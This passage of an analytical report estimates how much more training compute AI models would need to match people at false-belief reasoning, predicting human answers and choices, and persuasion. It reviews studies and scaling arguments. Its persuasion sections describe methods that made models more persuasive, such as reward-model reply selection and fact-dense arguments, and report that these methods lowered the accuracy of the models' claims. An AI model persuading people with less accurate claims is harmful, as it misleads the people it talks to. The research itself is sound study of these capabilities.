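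Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that this comes from how people use the verb. We say "Alex thinks that Bo went to the store" when we don't know whether Bo went, or when we know that he didn't. If we know he went, we normally say "Alex knows". In ordinary text, "thinks" is therefore often a sign that the belief and the facts differ. A model can learn this pattern and apply it even when the character in the story saw everything.

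They also tested whether the verb causes the errors. In the instruction-tuned 7B model, they measured the difference in internal activity between matching "thinks" and "goes to get" passages. Adding this difference to the model's activity while it processed new "goes to get" passages raised accuracy on false-belief stories and lowered it on true-belief ones. Subtracting it while the model processed "thinks" passages did the reverse. They calculated the difference for each scenario from the other eleven, so the effect can't come from the details of one story.

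Using only the false-belief stories would give a very low compute multiple. Averaged over both endings, the 13B model scores 74% on them and the 32B model 91%, while people score about 83%. Interpolating between the two models, a model with about 1.6 times the parameters of the 13B model would match people. On the true-belief stories, however, the average falls from 84% at 7B to 55% at 32B, so on that trend no increase in size would be enough. The estimate of 1.6 would mostly measure the increase in size needed for a stronger association between "thinks" and the old location, which is a verbal habit and not an understanding of what Ed knows.

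The estimate of 10 to 100 times is safer because it uses all 192 passages, on which a model that always named the old place would score no better than by guessing. But the overall score can rise even when the score on one kind of story falls sharply, as the table shows.

The total is also sensitive to the details of testing. Trott and colleagues list the base version of OLMo 2 13B among their best performers, with scores around 74.5%, but the same model averages 64% in the table. The two groups calculated word probabilities differently and used slightly different endings, and the scores in the table come from before a short final phase of training. Whatever the cause, the difference of about 10 points is larger than the gap between the best model and people. At 8 points per tenfold increase in parameters, it would correspond to about 20 times as many parameters.

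The estimate also depends on the formula used to fit the scores. In the main fit by Kouwenhoven and colleagues, each additional billion parameters adds 0.05 to the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. Taken literally, that would close the gap from 74.5% to 82.7% with about 10 billion more parameters, which would make the model 1.8 times the size of the 13B model. But under this fit, going from 60 to 70 billion parameters helps as much as going from 1 to 11 billion. That seems implausible given how scaling usually works, so the logarithmic fit is the better basis for an estimate.

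### During and after text-prediction training

The pattern around "thinks" develops while the models learn to predict text. Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested 50 saved versions of each OLMo 2 model from different points in its training. This time, a model got credit for a passage only if it answered both endings correctly. As training went on, the scores on true-belief and false-belief stories moved apart, and the small models ended up better at true-belief stories while the larger ones ended up better at false-belief stories.

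The 7B model learned grammar much sooner than it learned to handle false beliefs. It passed 80% on a broad grammar test within 25 billion tokens, but needed at least 300 billion to stay above chance on the false-belief passages. By the usual formula, that is about 10²¹ FLOP for grammar and 1.3 × 10²² for false beliefs. The grammar score then remained stable, but the false-belief score went up and down, so spending more compute to train a single model on more text didn't reliably improve it. Kouwenhoven and colleagues searched the public training data and found none of the 192 passages, so memorising the answers can't explain the results. The models may still have learned the general format from the many published stories of this kind.

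Post-training raised overall accuracy but didn't remove the imbalance. Instruction tuning multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 1.4 and recovered some of the accuracy lost on false-belief stories that end with "goes to get". Models with further training in reasoning had about 2.1 times the base models' odds overall, though this estimate is very uncertain. But they did worse on true-belief stories and on the "goes to get" false-belief stories, so their advantage was concentrated in the false-belief stories with "thinks". All of these models had to answer immediately, so the results don't show how robust reasoning models are when they can write out their reasoning first.

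Kouwenhoven and colleagues think a model might do some real reasoning about beliefs even when the verb and familiar story patterns sway its answer, so they don't conclude that the models lack theory of mind. This is a fair point, because people show the same bias. Trott and colleagues found that "thinks" also made people more likely to name the old place, by about as much as in a typical model. But what the character had seen affected people's answers far more than any model's, so the verb seems to rarely override the story for people.

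### What the scores can establish

Hu and colleagues describe two ways this kind of test can mislead. First, a model can give the right answer for the wrong reason. If Anne leaves a fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom, a model might predict that Anne will look in the kitchen based only on the fact that forks are usually kept there. The balance of true-belief and false-belief stories in the 192 passages also guards against this shortcut. Second, a developer might update a model on the test questions it failed, so Hu and colleagues recommend open models, which stay fixed after release.

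A model can also give a wrong answer on a false-belief test for reasons unrelated to its ability to track beliefs. A child watching a story acted out with dolls sees many things that nobody mentions, but in a written story the writer chose every detail, so readers look for a reason for each one. If the text adds that Sam can't smell or taste what is in the bag, a reader may take this as a hint that she will rely on the label.

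Something similar could explain part of the trouble with true beliefs. "Ed thinks the keys are in the" is an odd way to continue a story in which Ed has just watched Seana move the keys. The 13B model's score of 19% might reflect this wording as much as its grasp of what Ed knows, just as the children seem to suspect a trick in true-belief questions. The same model scores 90% with an action ending, which avoids this problem.

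It may still be possible to estimate how much compute a model would need to match people's answers. But average accuracy is a lenient test of that match, because a model could reach 82.7% while making its mistakes on different passages from people. Trott and colleagues checked how well each model predicted which passages people found easy or hard. Larger models did better, but the best one explained only 26% of the variation.

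A stricter target would be about 83% on each of the four kinds of passage, so that success on one kind couldn't make up for failure on another. In the OLMo 2 table, the lowest of the four scores is 25% for the 1B model, 4% for the 7B, 19% for the 13B and 35% for the 32B. These scores are too few and too irregular to fit a curve to, so this report gives no compute multiple for this target.

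## How much more compute would predicting and persuading people take?

The compute multiples for false-belief stories came from a slope that Trott and colleagues fitted for another purpose. Ziems and colleagues directly report multiples for predicting what people will say and do, ranging from about 40 to more than 1,000. For persuasion, researchers have measured how much more persuasive models become with each tenfold increase in compute. But the most natural target for persuasion is a skilled human's performance, which current models have already exceeded in text conversations.

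### Three published multiples

In the controlled part of their work, Ziems and colleagues compared 85 models with 0.2 to 12 billion parameters, all with the same design and trained on the same collection of web text. The fitted lines use only the compute-optimal model at each budget, so each line is fitted to far fewer than 85 points. In these fits, compute explains 97% of the variation in loss on the psychology experiments (r² = 0.97), 88% on the panel study and 85% on the survey answers. The best current scores come from the 35 existing base models, which have up to 70 billion parameters.

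For the survey task, the model reads seven facts about the group, including its country, age and education. For the choice task, it reads the transcript of an experiment up to the choice in question. The transcripts come from Psych-101, a large collection. The panel study is *Americans' Changing Lives*, which began in 1986. The 2019 answers to predict include how often a person talks on the telephone with friends, neighbours or relatives.

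| What the model predicts | Best open base model now | Target | Compute multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of survey answers in Myanmar | loss of 0.48 | loss near zero | about 83 |
| Next choice in one psychology experiment | 72% (Qwen2.5 14B) | 90% | about 40 |
| Answers in the 2019 round of the panel study | 65% (Yi 1.5 34B) | 70% | over 1,000 |

All three multiples are for extra compute used to train models to predict the same kind of web text, with the best split between model size and amount of text, and no post-training. The slope comes from the small models, and the starting score comes from larger models that other developers trained on other text, so the multiples also depend on the slope being the same for those larger models.

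### What 83 times the compute would buy in Myanmar

The loss on the survey task is the KL divergence, which measures how far the predicted split of answers is from the real one. It is zero when the two match. If 60% of a group say yes to a question and 40% say no, a model that predicts only about one in six will say yes has a loss of 0.48.

The multiple of 83 treats the fit as a straight line down to zero, although Ziems and colleagues write it as a power law. If their slope of 0.25 is the exponent of that power law, the loss after 83 times the compute would be

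0.48 / 83^0.25 = 0.16

The published power law and the arithmetic behind the 83 are inconsistent, so at least one of them must use the slope incorrectly. The paper calls all these fits "log-linear", which could describe either use of the slope.

A loss of 0.16 would still be a large improvement. In the example, the model would predict that just under a third of the group would say yes. The loss would also be lower than the best current score for any of the 17 countries and regions in the data, India's 0.23, which is a better target than zero. Bringing Myanmar down to 0.23 would take about 10 times the compute on the straight line and about 19 times on the power law, so the two readings give similar estimates here.

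The existing models give a reason to doubt even those figures. Compute explains about 90% of the variation in loss on Myanmar among the controlled models, but general benchmark scores explain only 8% among the 35 existing models. The controlled models all learned from the same text, while the existing ones learned from different collections. The amount of text about Myanmar in each collection may matter more than the model's general ability.

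Ziems and colleagues counted mentions of ten large cities per country in a sample of 1 billion tokens from the web text behind the controlled models. Canadian cities came up 27,107 times, Indian cities 12,601 times and Myanmar's 761 times. Survey predictions tended to follow general ability more closely for countries whose cities appeared more often (rank correlation 0.8). The counts cover only eight countries, and the pattern isn't exact. Pakistan's cities came up nearly five times as often as Myanmar's, but predictions for Pakistan followed general ability slightly less closely.

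Even where general ability helps, some parts of it help more than others. For Canada, the accuracy of survey predictions tracked scores on tests of everyday common sense most closely and scores on programming tests least. A developer could therefore use a lot of compute to improve a model's programming without making it much better at predicting survey answers.

### Choices that stay hard to predict

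The 40-fold estimate comes from a bandit task, in which a participant repeatedly picks one of several options with unknown payoffs, deciding each time whether to stay with the best one so far or try another. Going from 72% to 90% correct predictions requires the loss to fall from 0.7 to 0.2. If Ziems and colleagues used the same straight-line arithmetic as for Myanmar, the slope must be about 0.31. Treating that slope as an exponent would raise the estimate only from 40-fold to about 55-fold.

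A bigger problem is that this experiment is a favourable case, because it has the closest fit between compute and loss of all the choice experiments. People also choose inconsistently, so 90% may be more than any predictor could reach.

For at least a third of the choice experiments, Ziems and colleagues don't expect scale alone to improve predictions. In one of these, more compute doesn't reduce the loss at all. The options' payoffs were correlated, so a participant who tried one option also learned something about the others. In seven other experiments, the loss explains less than 30% of the variation in accuracy. One of the seven studied how people keep learning without forgetting what they learned earlier. Compute explains 82% of the variation in loss there, but loss explains only 8% of the variation in accuracy.

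A weak link between loss and accuracy may be less serious than it looks because, as with the survey answers, a model can get much better at describing people while its single best guess, and therefore its accuracy, stays the same.

On the other hand, the count of eight favors scaling because it leaves out three experiments in which loss predicts accuracy reasonably well but the fall in loss with compute isn't statistically significant. With these included, eleven of about two dozen experiments have at least one weak link.

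The four experiments that improve most reliably are all bandit tasks with steady, independent payoffs. Several of the least reliable involve behavior that differs a lot between people, including how heavily they discount future rewards and how averse they are to risk. Risk aversion can also vary in the same person from one session to the next.

A model might do badly on such experiments for a simple reason, such as failing to follow the prompt's format. To check this, Ziems and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, training each one further on about 16 million tokens of transcripts from the experiments. They then compared model sizes on five of the weakest experiments and, as a control, on two strong ones.

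Larger models did significantly better on both strong experiments. Of the five weak experiments, only the one on discounting future rewards showed a significant gain. The original problem there was probably that the participants differed from the people web text describes. On the other four, larger models showed no significant gain even after training on the right kind of data. However, the largest model in each family had at most 14 times as many parameters as the smallest, so larger increases might still bring gains.

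### Forecasting people's lives

In the panel study, raising accuracy from 65% to 70% requires the loss to fall from 0.9 to 0.54. Ziems and colleagues estimate that this would take over 1,000 times the compute. The starting model, Yi 1.5 34B, had already been trained on 3.6 trillion tokens. They also expect accuracy to stop rising at about 77%, however far the trend continues.

That ceiling assumes that accuracy rises in a straight line as loss falls. At five points for each 0.36 of loss, removing the whole 0.9 adds 12.5 points to 65, which makes 77.5. But a model with zero loss gives the right answer a probability of 100% every time, so its accuracy is also 100%, and the line must bend upwards before loss reaches zero. Accuracy probably does have some limit, because people fall ill, divorce or change their minds between rounds, but extending the line can't show where that limit is.

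The "over 1,000" multiple is also sensitive to how the slope is interpreted. If the multiple comes from the same arithmetic as the Myanmar estimate, the slope is at most about 0.12, and reading that as an exponent would reduce the multiple to about 70. There is reasonable evidence that people's later lives are harder to forecast than their choices or opinions, but "over 1,000" is a poor guide to how much harder.

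### Forty-five models and twenty sets of answers

Ziems and colleagues tested only base models. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) compared 45 models with and without post-training, from 0.5 to 405 billion parameters. It combined 20 existing collections of human answers, including opinion surveys, moral dilemmas, risky choices and personality questionnaires, with participants from more than 130 countries. The model reads a question and a description of a group, and predicts what share of the group gave each answer.

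A model scores 100 if it predicts the division exactly and 0 if it does no better than assuming every option is equally popular. If 80% of people chose one of two options, a model that predicted 62% would score roughly 40. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. Most models scored below 20, and ten scored below zero.

In the four model families that Hu, Baumann and colleagues could compare across sizes, the score rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of parameters. The rise can be uneven, however. Among the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, the 3-billion-parameter model scored −12.0, the 32-billion one 23.8 and the 72-billion one 27.6. The score therefore rose by about 35 points per tenfold increase in size between the 3-billion and 32-billion models, and by about 11 between the 32-billion and 72-billion models. Part of the first gain probably reflects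 trouble with the answer format, because the instruction-tuned models had to write out their predictions as percentages.

At 11 points per tenfold increase, going from the 27.6 of Qwen2.5 72B to 40.8 would take about 16 times the parameters. With the same amount of text and the same post-training, that would take about 16 times the training compute. If the amount of text grew in proportion to the parameters, it would take about 260 times the compute. Both estimates are weak because the slope comes from only two models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is closed, so outsiders also can't tell how much of its score comes from size.

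Extra inference compute made almost no difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored slightly lower, 39.5, when it could write up to 4,000 tokens of reasoning before answering. Reasoning changed three other models' scores by less than 1.5 points. Hu, Baumann and colleagues suspect that step-by-step reasoning is too rational to match people, who often answer by rule of thumb.

Instruction tuning raised the score by up to 40 points where most people gave the same answer, but lowered it where people were most divided. Instruction tuning encourages a model to settle on one good answer, which doesn't exist when a population is divided.

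On questionnaires about Machiavellian attitudes and belief in conspiracies, and on ratings of jokes, even the best models' predictions were often less accurate than assuming an even split of answers. Post-training to avoid objectionable views may be one cause. If so, a larger model with the same post-training could have the same trouble.

In SimBench, models predicted stated opinions better than choices, such as gambles and moral dilemmas. They improved quickly on many Psych-101 experiments, but there the model usually sees a participant's earlier choices, whereas in SimBench it has only a single question and a description of the group. To give a compute multiple for "predicting behaviour", we therefore need to specify how much information the model has about the person beforehand.

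### Persuasion and model size

To measure persuasion, researchers record how many points people's agreement with a statement moves on a scale from 0 to 100.

*Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) tested 720 messages, written by 24 models on ten US political issues, in a randomised experiment with 25,982 people. The models ranged from about 70 million parameters up to GPT-4, according to the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024). The best models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or smaller. Larger models seemed to be more persuasive simply because they more often completed the task, meaning that they wrote coherently and stayed on topic. A model that already does this every time can't become more persuasive by improving at it, so a curve fitted to models that sometimes fail would overstate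 the gains from more compute.

Conversations leave more room for skill because the model can respond to what the other person says. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. A typical conversation lasted about nine minutes. GPT-4o moved opinions 41% more in conversation than with a single 200-word message.

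The models covered more than four orders of magnitude of training compute. The gain from each tenfold increase depended on which models went into the fit:

| Models in the fit | Gain per tenfold increase in compute | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.59 points | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| Open models with identical chat training | 1.83 points | 1.42 to 2.25 |
| Models with their developers' own post-training | 0.32 points | −1.18 to 1.85 |

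The second row best isolates the effect of scale, because Hackenburg and colleagues gave all those models the same post-training. The third row covers the models most people use, but their post-training differs in ways outsiders can't see, which could hide an effect of scale or look like one.

Hackenburg and colleagues used the slope for all models to predict that 10 times the compute of the best models of mid-2025 would add 1.59 points of persuasion, and 100 times would add 3.19. This slope implies diminishing returns, because each additional point requires about 4.3 times as much compute as the one before.

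Post-training can matter more than scale. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions 3.5 points more than the August 2024 version, which was thought to have the same training compute. At 1.59 points per tenfold increase in compute, the August version would need about 160 times as much compute to gain 3.5 points with its post-training unchanged. The interval around that slope gives a range of about 44 to 1,900 times. The March version also moved opinions more than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which are both apparently much larger models.

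Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a reward model, which predicts how far a reply will move someone's opinion. At each turn the persuading model produced at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model picked one. This raised Llama 3.1 8B from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the August version of GPT-4o. The reward model was itself a version of GPT-4o, which is much larger than Llama 3.1 8B, so the result doesn't show that 8 billion parameters are enough. The method also used considerably more inference compute.

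The most persuasive models and prompts produced the largest number of factual claims per conversation. Each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points in persuasion. Telling a model to rely on facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than telling it to be as persuasive as possible. But the methods that increased persuasion also made the claims less accurate. A model can become more persuasive in this way without getting better at understanding the person it is talking to.

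### When the target is a skilled human

Human accuracy was the target in the compute estimate for false-belief stories. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides a similar target for persuasion. In the study, people and several recent models argued for the same ten British policy positions in text conversations. The human persuaders included crowd workers, the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions.

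The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations.

| Human persuaders | Change in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random crowd workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
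| Tournament's best performers | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

None of the 275 individual persuaders did reliably better than the AI average. Existing models already exceed this target, so the compute multiple is below one, though it is hard to say how far below. At 1.59 points per tenfold increase in compute, a lead of 4.6 points corresponds to a factor of nearly 800. But that slope comes from different models and a different experiment, and it is close to zero among models with their developers' own post-training.

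The conversion is even more doubtful because much of the AI's lead over experts comes from delivering more information in the time available. The elite debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words and began almost immediately. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to about 51 words and 92 seconds per reply, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. Conversations with the restricted AI had just as many turns as those with the unrestricted one, so shorter conversations don't explain the loss. Training a larger model wouldn't necessarily increase the information delivered in that time, and could even slow the replies.

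The advantage extended to behaviour as well as opinions. In a separate experiment, AI raised more than three times as much money for Save the Children as professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. But the canvassers, too, had to work by text, without the voice and face they could use at the door. These experiments provide no way to estimate how much compute an AI system would need to match them in person.

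## What do estimates based on general text prediction say?

Each estimate so far is based on a test of one ability. An older approach instead estimates how much compute a model would need to predict ordinary text as well as people do. The idea is that predicting text that well requires understanding both the people who wrote it and the people it describes.

### From predicting words to modelling beliefs

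The pseudonymous writer Gwern made a well-known version of this argument in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), an essay on OpenAI's GPT-3. He describes what a model learns as its loss falls, giving rough figures in bits per character. Loss in bits uses base-2 logarithms, so a fifty-fifty guess has a loss of one bit. Before the model has learned anything, its loss is 8 bits. Learning which letters are common brings that down to about 5, and learning to spell brings it to 3 or 4. At about 2 bits, the model's sentences start to make sense.

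After that, each new ability lowers the average only slightly. Suppose a model guesses at random whether a character called Janelle is "he" or "she". Gwern estimates that always getting this right would save less than 0.02 bits per character of text. Remembering whether a character is alive or dead saves far less.

Gwern puts human performance at about 0.7 bits per character and thinks the models' remaining errors come mostly from hard cases. One of his examples is a dinner scene in a novel where a dozen people scheme against each other. To predict what one of them will say next, it helps to know what that person wants and what they think the others know.

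The argument can be written as a formula. If the next word depends on which belief b a character holds, the best possible prediction is

P(word | text) = Σ P(b | text) × P(word | text, b)

where the sum runs over the beliefs the character might hold. In the Maxi story, a model that can't tell what Maxi believes has to split its probability between "blue" and "green", which costs it about one bit. To avoid that cost in every such story, its predictions must change with what Maxi saw. It needn't store anything we would recognise as a belief, but it has to behave as if it did.

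The blogger nostalgebraist, signing as nost (2021), points out in *larger language models may disappoint you* that much of text prediction is working out which mistakes a particular writer will make. A good predictor can therefore give a wrong answer because the text looks like the work of someone who doesn't know the right one, so a low score may understate what the model could do.

As Gwern admits, none of this shows that the required model is feasible. It might need more text than exists, or an impractically large amount of compute.

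### Gwern's factor of 2.2 million

In a footnote, Gwern estimates the compute using OpenAI's scaling law for general text:

L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

This is the same kind of power law as before, with C in petaflop/s-days, a unit of 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. GPT-3 took 3,640 of these units, or about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, which gives a loss of 1.73 per token. Gwern assumes that people would score half that, 0.86, and looks for the compute multiple x that gets there:

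2.57 × (3,640 × x)^(−0.048) = 0.86

By Gwern's extrapolation, halving GPT-3's loss on general web text would take about 2.2 million times its training compute, or about 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP, with text prediction as the only training. Gwern calls the extrapolation irresponsible, but *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (Kokotajlo, 2021) uses the result, rounded to 10³⁰ FLOP, as the compute needed to bring a model the size of a human brain to human level at predicting the next word.

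The weakest part of the estimate is the human score. Gwern found no human result on the kind of text behind the 1.73, so he relied on other tests, mainly LAMBADA. In LAMBADA, the model reads a short passage and has to supply its last word. In one example, a couple talk about an unplanned pregnancy and the fear of losing the baby, and the man asks whether the woman thinks he would want her to have a "miscarriage", which is the word the model must supply. LAMBADA includes only passages for which two people had independently found the right word.

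Results on LAMBADA come as perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between. GPT-3 scored 3.0 without examples and 1.92 with them. OpenAI put people somewhere between 1 and 2, and Gwern could find no source for that. If people score 2, GPT-3 had already overtaken them in its better setting. If they score 1, their loss is zero, which a power law never reaches. "Half of GPT-3's loss" is a guess within that range, and the estimate is extremely sensitive to it:

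| Assumed human loss, as a share of GPT-3's | Compute multiple, starting from GPT-3 |
|---|---|
| 90% | about 9 |
| 75% | about 400 |
| 50% | about 2 million |
| 40% | about 200 million |

The essay's other human figure, 0.7 bits per character, leads to a very different estimate. GPT-3's loss of 1.73, measured in natural logarithms, equals 2.5 bits per token. A token of English averages about four characters, so its loss is roughly 0.6 bits per character. By that measure, GPT-3 had matched people in 2020, and the compute multiple is one or less. This comparison is loose, because the human figure goes back to 1951 experiments in which people guessed the next letter of different texts, and results ranged from 0.6 to 1.3 bits. But the comparison behind the 2.2 million estimate is at least as loose.

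A mix-up of units also affects Gwern's comparison of GPT-2 and GPT-3. He says that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss, from 3.3 to 1.73, but the 3.3 is in base 2. In natural logarithms, which the 1.73 uses, it is 2.3, so the loss fell by only about a quarter. The 2.2 million figure doesn't change, because that calculation starts from GPT-3. But the large improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3 came with a much smaller fall in loss than Gwern thought. By his formula, using 1,000 times GPT-3's compute would lower the loss by 28%, slightly more than the fall from GPT-2 to GPT-3.

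The formula also has problems when extrapolated this far. Lukas Finnveden (2020) explains in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* that it eventually contradicts OpenAI's other scaling law, which relates loss to model size and data. Beyond about a trillion parameters, the formula predicts that reaching a given loss takes less compute than a single pass through the necessary data would. By that reasoning, 2.2 million is too low. But DeepMind's Chinchilla work later found a better split between model size and data, which reaches a given loss with less compute than the formula predicts.

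### Why another estimate is 700 times lower

Kokotajlo passed on a different objection from Finnveden to Gwern's calculation. The calculation takes the distance to human level from LAMBADA but the speed of improvement from general text, and GPT-3's loss was falling much faster on LAMBADA. Judging by the perplexities, the loss on LAMBADA fell by about half from GPT-2 to GPT-3, compared with a quarter for general text.

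Finnveden thought that if that faster progress continued, about 10²⁷ FLOP might be enough to match crowd workers' error rate on the tests most like next-word prediction. That is about 3,200 times GPT-3's compute, again with text prediction as the only training. If progress on LAMBADA slowed to the rate for general text, he would expect the requirement to be about 10³⁰ FLOP, similar to Gwern's estimate.

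The two estimates therefore differ mainly in the exponent. Halving the loss takes 3,200 times the compute if the exponent is about 0.086. An exponent of 0.048, which is more than half as large, raises that estimate by a factor of 700.

For social-cognitive abilities, the lower estimate seems more relevant, because many LAMBADA passages depend on what people in a conversation feel or intend. But the test was designed so that an attentive reader can work out the missing word, and loss on such a test usually can't keep falling quickly for long. Even for LAMBADA itself, I would expect 10²⁷ to be accurate only to within a factor of ten or so at best.

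### Where an ability sits in the loss

Both estimates assume that a model that predicts text as well as people do will also have people's abilities. In nost's view, this leaves out the most important thing: how much loss separates a model that has an ability from one that lacks it. The abilities we care about might all appear only with the last small reductions in loss, where the differences are too small to measure.

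A rough calculation suggests that a model could gain or lose the whole ability to understand false beliefs without any visible change in its overall loss. Suppose that one word in 10,000 (an invented frequency) depends on a character's false belief, and that understanding the belief lowers the loss on that word by one bit. The average reduction is 0.0001 bits per word, while GPT-3's total loss is about 3.5 bits per word. By Gwern's formula, 0.06% more compute would lower the total by the same amount.

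Models may learn to track beliefs relatively late. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), Gwern argues that models memorise a vast number of facts before they learn to reason, because facts lower the loss a lot and reasoning helps only occasionally. Tracking beliefs, like reasoning, probably helps only occasionally.

But nost also gives a reason to expect at least a weak form of belief tracking early. Because loss is logarithmic, raising the probability of the right word from 1% to 2% lowers the loss as much as raising it from 50% to 100%. Training therefore rewards a model most for improving its worst predictions, and the model tends to become passable at many things before excellent at any. On this view, a small model already tracks beliefs some of the time, and a larger one does so a little more often.

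The researcher janus pointed out in a reply to nost that gradual improvement can still produce sudden success on longer tasks. If a task takes 100 steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time almost never succeeds. At 99% it succeeds in about 37% of attempts, and at 99.9% in about 90%. A long negotiation may be partly like this, although people can often recover from a misunderstanding.

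### Do task scores follow the loss?

The main reply to nost's objection is that scores have mostly moved with loss in practice. Finnveden plotted the scores of eight models from the GPT-3 paper, in 11 categories of test, against their loss on general text. Scores in most categories improved steadily and at similar rates. The exceptions were arithmetic and unscrambling words, where scores stayed flat and then rose quickly, and a set of questions that people had written to fool language models, where only the largest model had begun to improve.

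From these trends, Finnveden estimated that near-perfect scores would require at least 1,000 times GPT-3's compute, and would more likely than not be achievable with 100,000 to 1 million times. These estimates assume the same kind of text-prediction training and up to 100 solved examples in the prompt. When he later added GPT-4, its average on the four tests with published scores was close to the trend.

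This is good evidence that loss predicts an average over many tests. It is weaker evidence about any one ability, and Finnveden doubted that even perfect scores would be much evidence of whether a model deeply understands particular people. The social tasks in earlier sections support his caution. In some experiments, Ziems and colleagues found that loss on the task itself barely predicted accuracy, and loss on general text is a less direct measure of performance on that task.

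### What models did with far less compute

Some sensitivity to false beliefs appeared with much less training compute than GPT-3 used. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model needed about 4% as much to stay above chance on the false-belief passages. GPT-4 matched people on Street and colleagues' statements about characters' thoughts. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 64 times GPT-3's compute. Gwern's figure is 35,000 times GPT-4's.

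The models that out-persuaded elite debaters in text are more recent, and their training compute isn't public, but it must be far below 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP. A training run that large would cost about $2.9 trillion at the prices Finnveden used in 2020, and $290 billion even if prices had since fallen tenfold.

These models also had post-training, which Gwern's calculation leaves out, so their success doesn't refute his estimate of what text prediction alone would need. But it does show that these abilities didn't require 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute. Either the models reached human-level text prediction with much less compute than he calculated, or they acquired the abilities without reaching it.

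The objection led nost to predict that larger models wouldn't be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not. This prediction has held up less well than the objection itself. GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 on the statements by Street and colleagues is hard to describe as the same ability with less noise, though the two models differed in more than size.

Matching people's average loss doesn't guarantee social abilities either. If the figure of 0.6 bits per character is about right, GPT-3 predicted text roughly as well as people, yet the later GPT-3.5 still answered that Sam would believe the label on a transparent bag. A model can make such errors and still match people's average loss because its memory for facts, names and stock phrases is far better than any person's. Strictly, Gwern's argument is about a model that predicts every string of text as well as a person does, but his calculation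 uses average loss. To estimate the compute for a social ability from text prediction, researchers would need human and model losses on the words that depend on what someone believes or wants.

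## What can the difference between ape and human brains tell us?

Estimates from text prediction depend on a human score that nobody has measured well. Another approach starts from a known outcome, the difference between chimpanzees and humans. Human brains are about three to four times the size of chimpanzee brains, and humans are far better at learning from one another. If brain size works like model size, a few times as much compute might produce a large gain in social ability.

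### From brain size to a multiple of 6 to 10

Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the future of AI, made this comparison on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023. A bigger brain is like a model with more parameters, he argues, and a longer childhood is like more training. The compute multiple is then

multiple = ratio of brain sizes × ratio of learning times

The first ratio depends on what one measures and at what age. According to CARTA's *Rate of CNS Development*, a human brain weighs 366 grams at birth and a chimpanzee's 136, a ratio of 2.7. At 18 months the ratio is above 3.3. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson (2023) also uses a ratio of about three, but counts synapses, the connections between brain cells.

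Learning time is harder to estimate. Male chimpanzees reach their adult weight at 12 and male humans at 18, according to The Conversation's *Why do human children stay so small for so long*. That makes a human childhood 1.5 times as long. Davidson puts the ratio of learning times between one and two.

| Brain size ratio | Learning time ratio | Compute multiple |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 |
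| 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 |

The last row, which Davidson rounds to 10, is the extra compute a developer would need to triple both a model's size and its training text, as compute-optimal training requires. This didn't happen in human evolution, where learning time increased by much less than a factor of three. Shulman says that by the compute-optimal standard, a brain of human size ought to have many millions of years of education. At 20 tokens per synapse, 10¹⁴ synapses would indeed need 2 × 10¹⁵ tokens, or about 20 million years of nonstop speech.

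A multiple of 6 to 10 is a fair summary, but it doesn't specify everything a compute multiple should. It starts from a chimpanzee, and nobody knows which AI model, if any, corresponds to one. The training method also differs, because a human child hears language from birth and a wild chimpanzee doesn't. And the calculation counts only learning within one lifetime, although both brains start with a structure that evolved over a very long time.

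Differences among people also suggest that brain size alone explains little of the gap in cognitive ability between apes and humans. Shulman cites a correlation of 0.25 to 0.3 between brain size and cognitive ability, and calculates that doubling a brain's size would add about two standard deviations of ability. That would be a large gain for one person, but it seems small compared with the gap between the two species.

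Davidson doesn't rely on the factor of 10 either. In a longer report for the funder Coefficient Giving, his best guess is that AI that could do nearly all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective compute (a measure that also counts better algorithms) as AI that could do 20% of them, weighted by economic value. He calls the size of this gap very uncertain.

### Children, chimpanzees and orangutans on the same tests

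The argument depends on whether humans are better than apes at social tasks in particular, and by how much. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) is the largest direct comparison. It tested 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half on the same 16 tasks. The apes lived in African and Indonesian sanctuaries and had grown up in close contact with people. Each participant spent three to five hours on the tasks, spread over several days.

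Ten tasks were about the physical world, such as tracking a reward after someone moved it or choosing the larger of two quantities. The six social tasks covered learning from a demonstration, communicating by gesture, and "theory of mind", measured by whether the participant followed someone's gaze and understood what a person had tried and failed to do.

| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
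|---|---|---|---|
| Physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| – Social learning | 86% | 10% | 7% |
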